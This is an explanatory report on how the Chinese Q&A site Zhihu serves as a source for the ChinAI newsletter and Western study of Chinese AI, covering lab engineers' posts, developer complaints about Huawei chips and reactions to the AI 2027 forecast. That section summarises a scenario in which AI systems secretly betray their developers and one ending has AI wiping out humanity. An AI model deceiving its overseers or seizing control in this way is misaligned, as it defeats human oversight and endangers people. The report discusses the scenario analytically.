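# Zhihu as a source for the ChinAI newsletter and Western study of Chinese AI debate

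## What are Zhihu and ChinAI, and why do foreign analysts read Zhihu?

Zhihu, which opened in 2011, is the largest question-and-answer site in China. English-language reporters usually compare it to the American site Quora. Its users write about topics such as cooking, careers and mathematics, and they were arguing about AI well before ChatGPT made the subject popular. ChinAI is an English-language newsletter, running since 2018, in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing on AI. Zhihu is one of the sources Ding has used.

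Foreign analysts read Zhihu because few outsiders can talk with the engineers who build Chinese models, and the engineers' employers and government mostly publish documents that present things favorably. On Zhihu, some of those engineers, along with many students and amateurs, tell each other what they think.

### How the site works

A Zhihu page starts with a question, which anyone with an account can post or answer. Each answer keeps its own author and appears alongside the others, unlike on Wikipedia, where editors work towards one agreed text. A busy thread (one question with all its answers) can therefore contain many direct contradictions. Readers vote answers up or down and comment underneath. When a company releases a new model, users very often ask some version of "How should one evaluate this?", which encourages verdicts more than explanations.

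Votes only partly decide which answer a visitor sees first. Zhihu's *2025 Annual Report* describes a ranking algorithm, TopicRank, and a newer model that combines AI with users' reactions to sort posts by quality and push weak ones down. By mid-2026, the company was doing this with a large language model that also checks posts against outside evidence, according to Zhihu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The order of answers therefore reflects both what readers liked and what the company's software rated as credible. An analyst who wants to know only what readers liked can look at the vote counts.

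Users can also publish column posts, which are articles under the author's own heading rather than answers to a question. Organisations write them as well as individuals, so a laboratory can use one to present its own work.

Some authors give their real names and employers, while others use only a handle. Zhihu verifies some professionals and gives the more prominent ones the title of "Honored Creator". In the first half of 2026 it added two kinds of verification, one for achievements in research and professional competitions and one for open-source software projects. The second seems well suited to people who write about AI models. When an author uses an unverified handle, readers can judge the post only by its text.

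### From invitation list to mass platform

For its first two years, Zhihu admitted people by invitation only. Many early members worked in technology or invested in it, and they gave the site its reputation for serious answers. In 2013 the company opened registration to the public, and the new users changed the subjects discussed on the site and the company's business.

Zhihu's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) reports an average of 105.3 million monthly active users for 2023 and 83.0 million for 2024, a fall of about a fifth. These figures include mobile devices that open the app at least once in a month and logged-in visitors to the website, with duplicates removed. They exclude people who reach a thread through a search engine and read it in a browser without logging in.

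Zhihu presents its shrinking audience as a choice. Its chief financial officer, Wang Han, told Ann Cao in *Zhihu, a Quora-like Q&A platform, bets on AI search* that the company was returning to its core of well-educated users and had given up the blind pursuit of monthly numbers. Wang compared the site to Tsinghua and Peking University, which nobody judges by the standards of Disney. A finance chief has good reason to describe the decline this way, but Zhihu had also cut its spending on attracting new community users by more than 80%, which fits Wang's account.

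That interview, from April 2025, also contains the last monthly user figure the company has released, "over 81 million". Zhihu's filings for 2025 and the first half of 2026 describe the monthly user base as stable but give no number for it. Instead, the filings give a monthly average for paying members, which was 13.1 million in early 2026. If the company's account is accurate, around 80 million monthly users is a fair guess for the present.

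Zhihu's figures on its users' age and sex need more care. In December 2025, it reported that 73.2% of active users were under 30 and 59.6% were women. Six months later, the shares were 51.5% and 46.8%. A stable user base does not normally change that much in half a year, so either many of the users were replaced or Zhihu changed its method. A change of method seems more likely.

Most of Zhihu's revenue now comes from sources other than expert answers. In the first half of 2026, paid content and licensing brought in 61.7% of revenue, much of it from a library of short fiction that Zhihu also turns into audio dramas and comics. AI threads are a small but growing part of the business. According to 金融界's *知乎三季度营收6.59亿元基本持平，营销服务收入同比增长5%重回正增长* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's third-quarter results, the number of long posts discussing AI quadrupled from a year earlier, and the number of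 creators from other fields who joined in rose by 172%. Zhihu gave no starting figures, so the growth could be from a small base. By then the whole site held more than a billion pieces of content.

Zhihu also offers its own AI products, including an answer tool called Zhida. TechNode's *China's Zhihu introduces AI tool to respond to users' questions* (2024) reported that Zhida launched on Zhihaitu, a language model that Zhihu built with the startup ModelBest. In November 2026, Zhihu confirmed that a fund to which it had committed 1.5 billion yuan, about 35% of its cash and short-term investments, had indirectly bought a small stake in DeepSeek, one of the Chinese AI labs its users review. 毕 (2026), in *知乎砸15亿元布局AI，还投资了DeepSeek，CEO*, puts that stake at a low single-digit percentage, and Zhihu owns less than 30% of the fund.

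### ChinAI and the language gap

Ding was born in Shanghai, moved to Iowa City at the age of three and kept up Chinese at a weekend school. The newsletter grew out of an internship. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, a podcast interview, Ding recalls studying for a master's at Oxford when the Centre for the Governance of AI there advertised for interns, preferably ones who knew Chinese. Ding joined and began a report on China's AI development. The research turned up many Chinese texts that hardly any Western analysts had studied, including a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by the technology company Tencent and a government-affiliated think tank. Ding translated parts of the book and emailed them to colleagues, who liked them. The emails became weekly, and the mailing list became a newsletter.

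Ding describes the premise of *ChinAI Newsletter* as a bet that, on many questions about Chinese AI, "the people with the most knowledge and insight are Chinese people themselves", and that they share what they know in Chinese. The sources include government departments, think tanks, the press and "self-media", the Chinese term for channels that individuals run themselves. Zhihu belongs to this last group. *ChinAI Newsletter #14*, an early issue, promised writings on policy and strategy from Chinese "thinkers" and gave most of its space to a philosopher's long essay on superintelligence. By 2023 Ding was describing the writers as scholars and bloggers, a wider scope that could include an engineer's forum post.

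ChinAI passed 10,000 subscribers when it was about four years old. It still comes out almost every week, with twelve issues between early March and early June 2026. Ding picks the texts, and told McKinsey that the choice was usually something "I really enjoyed reading that week". In a regular roundup, which the 365th issue explains, Ding previews ten recent articles from the usual sources and readers vote on which one to translate next. Posts therefore reach English readers because they interested Ding and sometimes the subscribers, and are not necessarily typical.

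Foreign analysts read Zhihu and ChinAI against the background of an imbalance in who can read whom. Ding (2019), in *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*, observed that Chinese outlets translate and analyse a new result from DeepMind or OpenAI within a day or two. The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) quotes him as saying that most Chinese researchers can read English, while very little reading happens in the other direction. A host of the McKinsey podcast compared the arrangement to a one-way mirror. This is a translator's impression, which none of these pieces tested with measurements, but it would be hard to find anyone working on the subject who disagrees.

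Ding thought the imbalance led Westerners to overrate Chinese AI. Tencent is the best example. While headlines in English were about China's technology giants outspending Silicon Valley, the investment writer Li Guofei interviewed people inside Tencent and published an essay in Chinese on what they described. The company's customer data was scattered across departments that treated it as private property. The team behind the advertising algorithms on WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, had no access to the WeChat team's data. Very few engineers worked full-time on improving algorithms. Ding was still warning about overestimation in 2023. Chinese models have improved so much since then that Westerners may now underrate them, but in either case analysts need to read more than the headlines.

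Machine translation has removed much of the language barrier. An analyst who knows no Chinese can paste a thread into a chatbot and get a usable English version in seconds. But it still takes skill to choose the right thread from a billion pieces of content and to tell an insider from a confident student.

### What practitioners' answers contain

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, a Zhihu user asked how to evaluate it, and the replies give an idea of what a technical answer looks like. DataFunSummit's *How to Evaluate OpenAI's Super Conversational Model ChatGPT?*, a digest from a Chinese community of data and AI engineers, condensed some of the highly upvoted replies, including one by Cao Yue, a computer-vision researcher.

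Cao Yue said that many older researchers in language processing still thought in terms of BERT, Google's 2018 model that people adapted to one task at a time, while those who arrived after GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger 2020 model, had a broader view of what such systems could do. Researchers in China also had trouble getting access to GPT-3 through OpenAI's programming interface, which Cao Yue believed held back domestic work.

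Cao Yue then admitted to having misunderstood in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. Cao had come to see it as something that emerges when text-predicting models get large enough. Cao thought it would be hard to make the same thing work for images, because the outputs of vision tasks take such different forms (a label, a box, an outline), and pointed to projects such as pix2seq and Unified-IO that were trying to put them all into one format. The answer also followed OpenAI's path from GPT-3 to InstructGPT, which learned from a new signal, people's judgements of its output. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

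Another reply in the digest came from a user with the handle Trinkle, who said they had helped train ChatGPT. Trinkle advised making the training of the reward model (the part that scores answers in place of a human) more efficient, writing a fast RLHF library to replace the existing tools, and focusing on the quality and variety of the data. The handle doesn't prove who wrote the reply, but someone who had done that work would care about these problems.

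Foreign analysts were also missing this kind of thing. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine Asterisk, Ding mentioned a review of 26 large language models from China's labs that had found nothing like InstructGPT. Ding suspected that the method took a lot of engineering know-how that is very hard to get from reading the InstructGPT paper. The review, *Trends in China's LLMs*, drew on Zhihu threads and WeChat accounts as well as published research.

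Official documents and company papers can't replace Zhihu discussions. Officials write plans to set targets, and companies write papers to present an architecture and favorable benchmark scores. The people who draft them have no reason to record that they or their senior colleagues misread the field. Sometimes there is no paper at all. According to Ding, Wu Dao 2.0, a Chinese model that excited Western observers in 2021, came with neither a paper nor a public interface, and two years later nobody talked about it. In such cases, an argument among people close to the work may be the only technical discussion an outsider can find.

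Zhihu's format also helps analysts because it shows rival answers to a question together, often from people who have used the same model and think another answer is wrong. An article on a WeChat public account, another common source for translators, presents only one view.

Since about 2025, foreign readers have had a second source in X. *Chinese AI Researchers Are Finding Their Voice on X* (Yang, 2026) reports that researchers at Chinese labs are flocking there to explain their work, recruit and shape the global conversation about AI. Much of what they post is in English and needs no translation. But mainland users have to get around the state's blocks to reach X. A researcher who posts there is speaking at least partly to foreigners, while people on Zhihu write mainly for others in China.

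## How have ChinAI and Western institutes used Zhihu, and what did it show about Chinese labs?

ChinAI draws on Zhihu only occasionally. One issue from 2021 consists of notes on a single thread, but in the spring of 2026 Ding linked to WeChat ten times as often as to Zhihu. The most informative Zhihu posts about Chinese labs reached foreign readers through ChinaTalk, another English-language newsletter. In 2025 it quoted engineers at the startup Moonshot AI and developers struggling with Huawei's chips. The American research institutes that translate Chinese documents seem to have kept mostly to official texts.

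### How Ding makes an issue

For most issues, Ding translates one text in full and writes a digest of it for English-speaking readers. Ding told McKinsey that the text can be an article, a government white paper or a blog post. The full translation usually goes into a public Google Doc, while the newsletter gives background and comments on the passages Ding found most interesting. ChinAI's *Cloudwalk*, for example, starts with a link to the full translation, then explains that Cloudwalk is one of China's four big computer-vision startups and had just raised 1.8 billion yuan. The translations are informal, but readers can check Ding's digest against the full translation.

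About every eighth issue is a roundup in which subscribers vote on the next translation. Paying subscribers' votes count for more, according to ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*. Two readers voted in the comments under that issue, and one admitted being biased towards a lecture by a professor whose course they had taken. Others may have voted by email. Each preview links to the Chinese original, so anyone can machine-translate the nine articles that lose.

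The podcast version of the newsletter lists the links from each issue, so the sources of the texts can be counted. The table covers the seven issues in Ding's feed between 16 March and 11 May 2026. The table does not include issue 354.

| Issue | Date (2026) | WeChat links | Zhihu links | Google Docs links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 351 | 16 March | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 352 | 23 March | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 353 | 6 April | 0 | 0 | 0 |
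| 355 | 20 April | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 356 | 27 April | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 357 | 4 May | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 358 | 11 May | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 1 | 6 |

The one Zhihu link leads to a column post by Leiphone, a technology trade outlet, in a regular series. Leiphone could have published the same text on WeChat, so none of the direct links in these two months leads to the kind of argument among practitioners that makes Zhihu unusual.

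The six Google Docs links lead to Ding's translations, so they don't show where the originals appeared. One is a report by a government think tank, but the other five could be from Zhihu, which puts Zhihu's share of the 17 texts between 6% and 35%. The lower figure is more likely because the titles of those five read like magazine articles. Most of the direct links come from a single roundup, so the results could be rather different for another two months, and a count from 2026 is weak evidence about the newsletter's earlier years.

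The weekly newsletter Zhihu Frontier offers more of Zhihu in English, on subjects such as DeepSeek's architecture and the market for AI agents. Its front page does not name a publisher. The newsletter seems to have few readers. None of its twelve issues from January to April 2026 showed more than one like, while each of Ding's issues that spring got between 12 and 68.

### PanGu and the missing training

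In April 2021, Huawei and three partners released PanGu-α, a Chinese language model with 207 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Zhihu users discussed the model, and Ding devoted the 141st issue of ChinAI, *The PanGu Origin Story*, to notes on their thread. Notes suit a thread better than a full translation does, because the answers overlap so much.

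VentureBeat credited Huawei in the headline of its article on PanGu, *Huawei trained the Chinese-language equivalent of GPT-3*, but the startup Recurrent AI, Peking University and the state-sponsored Peng Cheng Lab had also worked on the model.

PanGu was a larger model than GPT-3, but its developers stopped training it early, after roughly a fifth of the computation used for GPT-3. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), the review of 26 Chinese models that Ding mentioned to Asterisk, gives 796 petaFLOP/s-days for PanGu's largest version and 3,650 for GPT-3, which puts PanGu at about 22% of GPT-3's total. A petaFLOP/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine performing a million billion calculations a second, or about 8.6 × 10^19 calculations. A table in the same review gives PanGu's total as 5.83 × 10^22 calculations, which is 675 petaFLOP/s-days,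 or 18% of GPT-3's total.

The developers saved the computation by stopping PanGu's training after 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). VentureBeat compared this with 499 billion for GPT-3 and called PanGu comparatively undertrained. But 499 billion is the size of GPT-3's dataset, and OpenAI trained the model on about 300 billion tokens. That is still more than seven times as much text, for a smaller model. It works out to about 0.2 tokens per parameter for PanGu and 1.7 for GPT-3.

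In 2021 many people still treated the number of parameters as a rough measure of how good a model was. The race to build larger models slowed after DeepMind showed with Chinchilla that more training data could matter as much as more parameters. By that standard, PanGu had been trained on very little data for its size.

Ding and Xiao attribute the early stop to a shortage of computing power, and they found the same thing at Alibaba, which had planned to train its PLUG model on 128 Nvidia A100 chips for 120 days but cut this to 35 days. The shortage did not affect every Chinese developer equally. Inspur, a server maker, used 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days of computing power to train its Yuan 1.0 model, more than OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

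All of these numbers were available without Zhihu. Ding and Xiao took PanGu's figures from the developers' paper, which anyone could read. A good Zhihu thread can help a reader see which number in a long paper matters, and perhaps why the developers arrived at it. That was useful in 2021, when few people outside China were reading such papers closely.

### National pride in the discussion of models

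Ding and Xiao also used Zhihu as evidence of how people in China talk about AI. They chose the most significant models released from 2020 to 2022, based on parameter count and training computation, and compared their funding, data, hardware and rules for access. They read papers, WeChat accounts, Zhihu threads and the mainstream press, and interviewed researchers at leading labs, some of whom had built the models.

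They concluded that technonationalism, the habit of treating technical achievements as a measure of national strength, was "quite prevalent" in both traditional and social media. People worried that China would miss the generative AI revolution without access to OpenAI's programming interface, but they were also proud of Chinese models. Companies advertised that they had trained on domestic hardware, but only three of the 26 projects, including PanGu, explicitly reported training without Nvidia's chips.

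The finding is plausible, but readers can't check the part that rests on Zhihu. None of the review's 50 references is a Zhihu thread, and Ding and Xiao don't report how many posts they read or how many were nationalist. "Prevalent" is therefore their impression, though a well-informed one.

Readers can check the review's technical claims against its sources in a way that they can't check Ding and Xiao's reading of the mood in a Zhihu thread. For example, the review's text gives the training compute for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan as about 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days, but its table gives less than a seventh of that. One of the two figures must be wrong, and readers can find out which by checking the Baidu paper that the review cites.

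### Moonshot's engineers on copying DeepSeek

Like ChinAI, ChinaTalk depends mainly on WeChat. ChinaTalk's *The WeChat AI Field Guide* recommends more than a dozen accounts there, from news outlets to the research arms of Alibaba and Tencent. It cautions that WeChat accounts often restrict comments, so readers may not find context beyond the article itself. For insiders' views, it suggests other sites, including Zhihu. It describes Zhihu as worse than in the 2010s, when the site was a center of liberal debate, but says scholars and technologists are still active there. Two of ChinaTalk's articles relied on them.

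One of these was about Kimi K2, a model that Moonshot AI released in July 2025. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, had earlier founded Recurrent AI, Huawei's partner on PanGu. K2 is a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. Many of its layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so the model uses a small part of its parameters at a time.

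ChinaTalk's *Kimi* translated posts in which Moonshot engineers explained, under their own names, how they had designed K2. Liu Shaowei wrote that the team had tested many alternative architectures before training began and that none really beat DeepSeek's V3. The team was already taking two risks, a much larger model and a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) called Muon, and did not want to add a third just to be original. They therefore kept V3's design but raised the number of experts from 256 to 384, cut attention heads to make up for it, used experts in every layer except the first, and put all the experts in one group.

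Another engineer, Su Jianlin, described how the team settled on so many experts. Sparsity is the total number of experts divided by the number that handle each token. For a long time, Moonshot ran its experiments at a sparsity of 8, using 8 of 64 experts. Then the engineers fixed some problems in their infrastructure, tried higher values and found that the model improved significantly. DeepSeek's V3 uses 8 of 256 experts, a sparsity of 32, and K2 uses 8 of 384, a sparsity of 48. Su wrote that it felt like fulfilling a prophecy DeepSeek had made.

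Anyone who downloads K2 can confirm how many experts it has. But the abandoned designs and the months spent at the wrong sparsity leave no trace in the finished model, so outsiders have to trust Liu and Su about them. Their account is easier to believe because they admit that their own designs lost to a competitor's, which engineers trying to show off would be unlikely to invent.

A third post, by Flood Sung, explained how Moonshot taught K2 to act as an agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools. The team used a model to make up the training data:

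1. The model invented hundreds of settings, such as food delivery or the social network Weibo, and then thousands of tools to use in them, such as one for placing an order.
2. Combining the tools in different ways gave hundreds of thousands of different agents. The team designed tasks for each, from simple to complex, with criteria for scoring them.
3. Simulated users with varied personalities gave the agents their tasks, and a simulator returned the results that real tools would have produced.
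4. The team scored each run against the criteria and kept the good ones for training.

This is a fairly complete recipe, although Sung left out the quantities and costs that a competitor would need to repeat it.

Justin Wong, also at Moonshot, wrote about why the company had released K2 openly. Moonshot wanted recognition, and Wong admitted that a closed K2 would have received much less attention. Outside developers had also adapted the model to run on Apple's machine-learning software within 24 hours, which Moonshot didn't have the staff to do. Wong mainly argued that openness forces a lab to be honest with itself, because anyone with the same weights should be able to reproduce its results, so tricks stop working.

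Yang had taken a very different view in February 2024, when he told Tencent News that it would probably be unreasonable for a company with a leading model to open-source it, and that laggards were the ones who might. ChinaTalk thinks DeepSeek's success changed minds at Moonshot. In posts that support this, Wong credits DeepSeek with proving that capability is the best advertisement and regrets that Moonshot did not prove it first. Moonshot was the biggest advertiser among China's AI firms in 2024, but it dropped most of its ads in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek's R1 model made headlines around the world.

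Wong's reasons for openness are the least reliable part of these posts, since they also publicize a new product. The technical posts are better evidence, and they suggest that Chinese labs at the time were learning from each other quickly and saying so in public. But they all come from one company, and engineers at a lab with a less successful model might have been less open.

### Developers' complaints about Huawei

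The other ChinaTalk article concerned a weakness that Huawei had no reason to publicise. Nvidia's hold on the AI chip market depends partly on CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on its chips. Huawei makes its own AI chips, called Ascend, and its equivalent of CUDA is called CANN. McMahon, in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*, used Zhihu to find out what CANN was like to work with. (McMahon had been a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where ChinAI began, and thanked Ding for comments on a draft.)

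In February 2025, an intern at a Chinese company described six months with Huawei's Ascend 910B as "a road full of pitfalls". The company was short of computing power, so interns could use only the 910B. When they hit a bug, they could seldom find a solution online and sometimes had to wait for Huawei's engineers to help. The post received 426 upvotes, and one commenter guessed that CANN would not be mature until 2027. An article from June 2024 had similar complaints. Its author found Huawei's documentation plentiful but disorganised, and wrote that public models would not run on Ascend until Huawei had optimised them, which was slow.

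A third source was a thread with more than 700,000 views. A senior software engineer with the handle Mingfei discussed there the adapter that connects Ascend chips to PyTorch, the most widely used software for building AI models. The adapter is a plugin maintained outside PyTorch. Mingfei pointed out that this causes problems when PyTorch's version changes or when developers use third-party extensions, and that it leaves gaps in testing.

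Complaints like these are a skewed sample, because people whose software works have little reason to post about it. A view count also includes readers who disagreed. But McMahon had other evidence. A Huawei researcher had told the Financial Times that CANN made Ascend chips "difficult and unstable to use". A Huawei engineer at a PyTorch meeting in Shanghai acknowledged that devices supported from outside the main code often have stability problems. Huawei's developer forums were nearly deserted, and the company was sending teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek to help them move their code. The intern also wrote the post to help other Ascend users and China's domestic computing industry, not out of hostility to Huawei.

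Foreigners could learn from Zhihu that people without Huawei's engineers beside them were still getting stuck using its Ascend chips in 2025. This would have been hard to find out elsewhere. PanGu's developers had trained their model on 2,048 of the chips in 2021, which could give the impression that the hardware was ready for anyone to use.

An analyst who relied on the 2025 complaints would now be too pessimistic about Chinese hardware, though. In mid-2026, ChinAI previewed an article on Meituan, a food-delivery company that had released what Ding called the first trillion-parameter model trained entirely on Chinese chips, using 50,000 of them. Ding added that reports that DeepSeek and Zhipu had already done this with their latest models were false. McMahon had expected some improvement. The complaint threads also contain solutions that other developers with the same bug can find.

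### What the institutes translate instead

The two best-known American translators of Chinese technology documents are the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and DigiChina, a project based at Stanford. Neither is known to have translated a full Zhihu thread, though such a translation may exist. DigiChina concentrates on policy, such as laws, regulations and national plans. CSET translates a wider range of documents, many from the state and organisations close to it.

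CSET's translation of the *White Paper on AI Framework Development (2022)* is a good example, because it covers some of the same ground as the complaints about Huawei. The original, from a state-affiliated think tank, explains why AI frameworks (software such as PyTorch) matter for AI development and describes Chinese ones in detail, including Huawei's MindSpore. It shows what technocrats in Beijing thought important, but Zhihu is the better source for what happens when an intern tries to run a model on a Huawei chip.

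CSET's own studies also use Chinese sources, but for a different purpose. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* describes the work of about 30 organisations to show how far China was carrying out its 2017 AI plan in fields such as brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. Institutional records suit that purpose better than forum posts, whose authors may be anonymous.

The institutes' habit of linking to archived copies would help people who work with Zhihu. CSET's translation of the white paper links to both the Chinese original and an archived copy, so readers can still check the text if the original disappears. This matters more for forum posts than for white papers, because users can rewrite or delete their posts at any time.

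## What have Zhihu posts shown about Chinese views of AI risk and US rivalry?

Zhihu users argue seriously about the dangers of advanced AI, but many suspect that American warnings are partly a way to hold China back. The evidence for this is more limited than the evidence about Chinese labs, and comes mainly from one thread in April 2025, an academic study of posts written before 2021, and a few remarks by engineers. An engineer at Moonshot knows things about Kimi K2 that outsiders don't, but nobody has inside knowledge of whether AI will escape human control, so the people posting have less of an advantage on this subject.

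### The thread on AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in early April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research, improve themselves and far surpass humans by the end of 2027. An American company called OpenBrain leads the race, while China concentrates its efforts in a company called DeepCent and steals an American model. In one ending, AI wipes out humanity with a bioweapon. In the other, a small American committee gets its AI under control just in time and makes a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence.

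On 4 April, a Zhihu user asked how to evaluate the AI 2027 forecast. The thread drew at least 36 answers, 238 followers and 155,480 views. Zhihu had locked it by 7 April, apparently because it was trending. Researchers described the answers in an English-language study of how Chinese platforms received the forecast.

Hu Yiming placed the forecast within an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" around OpenAI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Hu accepted that AI might progress quickly, but questioned whether alignment, getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, is as hard as the scenario assumes. Hu also thought that developing AGI in secret was itself dangerous. Zhang Shengwu doubted the forecast because unstable politics and human behaviour could disrupt both the timeline and the work on alignment.

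Two other users, Trisimo Cui Simo and Zhao Ling, dismissed it as "semi-science fiction" and suggested it was meant to influence American policy. Another user, Arima Kana, was also critical but gave it more credit because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had turned out well.

The suspicion about motives is the weakest of these arguments, since a forecast written to influence policy can still be right. Kokotajlo's record is a better reason to take the forecast seriously, although a good record on AI progress is weaker evidence of what the Chinese government would do. The study doesn't report how many votes each answer received, so the thread shows which arguments people made but not which ones persuaded people.

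The most persistent complaint was that the scenario is biased against China. One user asked why former OpenAI staff hated China when, by the user's figure, 28% of the company were Chinese immigrants. Some users wanted Beijing to "reunite with Taiwan" or take a harder line with the United States.

Their annoyance is understandable. In AI 2027, China is behind for most of the scenario and tries to catch up by theft, and then its own AI betrays it in secret negotiations with the American one. The scenario also describes a coup against the Communist Party and a democratic revolution. Hu's objection was more practical and concerned how the scenario treats semiconductor controls, which limit the chips Chinese labs can buy. A reader in China who takes AI 2027 as an argument for these controls has a reason to distrust the rest of it.

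This complaint was common in the thread, but people who answer a question about an American forecast of a race with China probably care about the rivalry more than most. Afra Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, would expect such answers from Zhihu. In an interview with a Chinese AI engineer in *Topology of "China AI"*, she described an "industrial party" on the site that treats manufacturing and self-sufficiency as the answer to geopolitical tension, which fits the technonationalism Ding and Xiao noticed.

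### What other platforms left out

The researchers searched Chinese news outlets, video sites, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, and used Deep Research, an AI search tool, to find more. They focused on 4 to 7 April, the first few days after the scenario came out, and analysed nine items.

| Item | Platform | Recorded reach | US-China race |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Doomsday timeline" article | WeChat, Sina Finance, The Paper | Not given | Missing from the timeline |
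| Question and answers | Zhihu | 155,480 views | Debated at length |
| Video walkthrough | Bilibili | 105 views | Mostly kept |
| Excerpt from an interview with Kokotajlo | Bilibili | 844 views | Missing |
| Short summary | Weibo | Not given | Mentioned briefly |
| Long essay by Liu Wei | Personal blog | Not given | Covered in detail |
| "A Science Fiction Article" | Juejin | 24 views | Covered in detail |
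| Column by Liu Pangpang | Tencent News | 1 like, 1 comment | Reduced to a joke |
| Short summary | Yumiok | Not given | Missing |

The "doomsday timeline" article probably had more readers than anything except the Zhihu thread, and may have had more than the thread too. The technology outlet Xinzhiyuan published it on WeChat, and two mainstream sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, then carried it. None of the eight dated entries in its timeline mentions China. The timeline skips mid-2026, when China "wakes up" to AGI in the original. Liu Pangpang kept that entry in a Tencent News column and joked that China had woken up ahead of schedule.

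The researchers think most of the omissions were self-censorship, with writers leaving out anything that might get their accounts deleted. That is likely for Xinzhiyuan, but the other cases are less clear. The Bilibili excerpt contains the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview. It lacks the section on racing China, but it also lacks a harmless one on whether superintelligence can transform science, so the uploader may just have stopped there. The Yumiok summary gives the scenario's length as 76 pages instead of 71, the same error as in the Xinzhiyuan article, so its author may have copied from that article without ever seeing the parts about China.

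Five of the nine items kept the rivalry in some form. Most of these were on small blogs or had tiny audiences, and the researchers concluded that less regulated platforms allowed more. The Zhihu thread doesn't fit that pattern, because it is on a large, moderated site and had about 180 times as many views as the next most viewed item with a view count. But its users mostly defended China, and the study mentions no answer that discussed the coup or the revolution, which would have been much riskier subjects.

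### Can censorship show what Beijing thinks?

The researchers also proposed using censorship as a signal of how seriously the Chinese government takes AGI. Western strategists would like to know this early, and officials may not announce it. If Beijing came to see AGI as an urgent matter of national security, the researchers would expect three changes:

1. Censors would block foreign AGI forecasts more consistently, especially those that show China in a geopolitical contest.
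2. Discussion inside China would become more uniform.
3. Officials would begin to promote an approved message about China's AI abilities and ambitions.

In April 2025, readers in China could open the website for the AI 2027 scenario without a VPN. If such material continued to circulate there, it might be a sign that AGI was not yet a security priority.

The researchers themselves weaken this idea by offering another explanation for the open website. Chinese censors concentrate on material that could mobilise large numbers of people, and hardly anyone was reading about AI 2027. Censors might therefore have left the site alone whether they were very worried about AGI or had never heard of it.

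Deletions are hard to interpret too. In early 2025, ChinaTalk interviewed Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the American lab that makes Claude. Amodei said that the concern was authoritarian government and that China might once have taken a more liberal path. Several WeChat accounts translated the interview. According to ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek, and a Procurement IP Manifesto*, one translation containing that passage disappeared, but others with the same passage stayed up on WeChat and elsewhere, including a full video on Bilibili. An analyst who had found only the deleted copy would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The passage was also about China's political system, which censors had reason to protect long before AGI became a concern.

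Greater uniformity could come from local officials rather than Beijing. The engineer Afra interviewed, identified only as H, said that DeepSeek needs approval for its public statements from the party's propaganda department in Hangzhou, its home city. H said the main reason was competition between regions, which guard their successful companies.

The signal would be more useful if analysts separated AGI from politics. Xinzhiyuan's article did this by accident, removing China but keeping the AI takeover and reporting that Kokotajlo had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 70%. Two mainstream sites published it, so superintelligence was not a forbidden subject in April 2025. If articles like this began to disappear, that would be worth noticing, but nine items from four days are too few for a baseline. For now, official policy is a better guide to the Chinese government's views.

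### What users worried about before ChatGPT

A single thread about an American scenario can't show what Zhihu users worry about when nobody has asked them about a race. A broader study gives some idea, though its evidence is old. In *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021) compared posts on Zhihu with articles on WeChat public accounts. They searched for "AI ethics" and "AI morality" and collected everything they could find from 2014 to the end of 2020. After removing duplicates, advertisements, plain news and very short posts, they had 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu answers. The answers came from 124 threads, three from each.

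The two coders recorded who wrote each text, which foreign sources it cited, what uses of AI it discussed and whether it presented AI as a risk or an opportunity. They also recorded up to three reasons and three recommendations. Both first coded the same 20 posts from each platform and resolved their disagreements. They then seem to have coded one platform each, so some of the difference between WeChat and Zhihu could come from how each person coded.

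Academics wrote 47.1% of the WeChat articles but only 14% of the Zhihu answers. On Zhihu, the "general public" wrote 65.3% of the answers, and people who said they worked in industry wrote 16.1%. "General public" included anyone anonymous or unverified, so some of them were probably engineers too.

| Overall view of AI | Zhihu | WeChat |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly a risk | 38.7% | 27.1% |
| Both risk and opportunity | 35.5% | 37.7% |
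| Mainly an opportunity | 19.4% | 7.1% |
| No assessment | 6.5% | 28.1% |

WeChat authors worried most about who is responsible when AI goes wrong (18.1% of concerns), privacy (16.5%) and bias (16.1%). On Zhihu, privacy made up only 2.9% of concerns. Users there were more concerned about losing their jobs (11.7%), inequality (9.4%) and human autonomy (9.4%). One user gave a Marxist account of job loss and inequality, arguing that capitalists would have to keep AI from getting too good because workers without wages can't buy anything. If society owned the machines instead, the user wrote, wage labour could end and people would work because they wanted to.

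Mao and Shi-Kupfer conclude that Zhihu users were especially concerned about the future of humanity, including the possibility that AI might surpass and threaten people, but their figures don't quite support this. They report 9.1% for such concerns on Zhihu, less than the 10.3% on WeChat. They also call job losses the second most common concern on Zhihu, but give no higher figure for any other concern. One of the numbers may be a misprint. Zhihu users did express fear of AI, particularly before 2018, and often illustrated it with *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror*.

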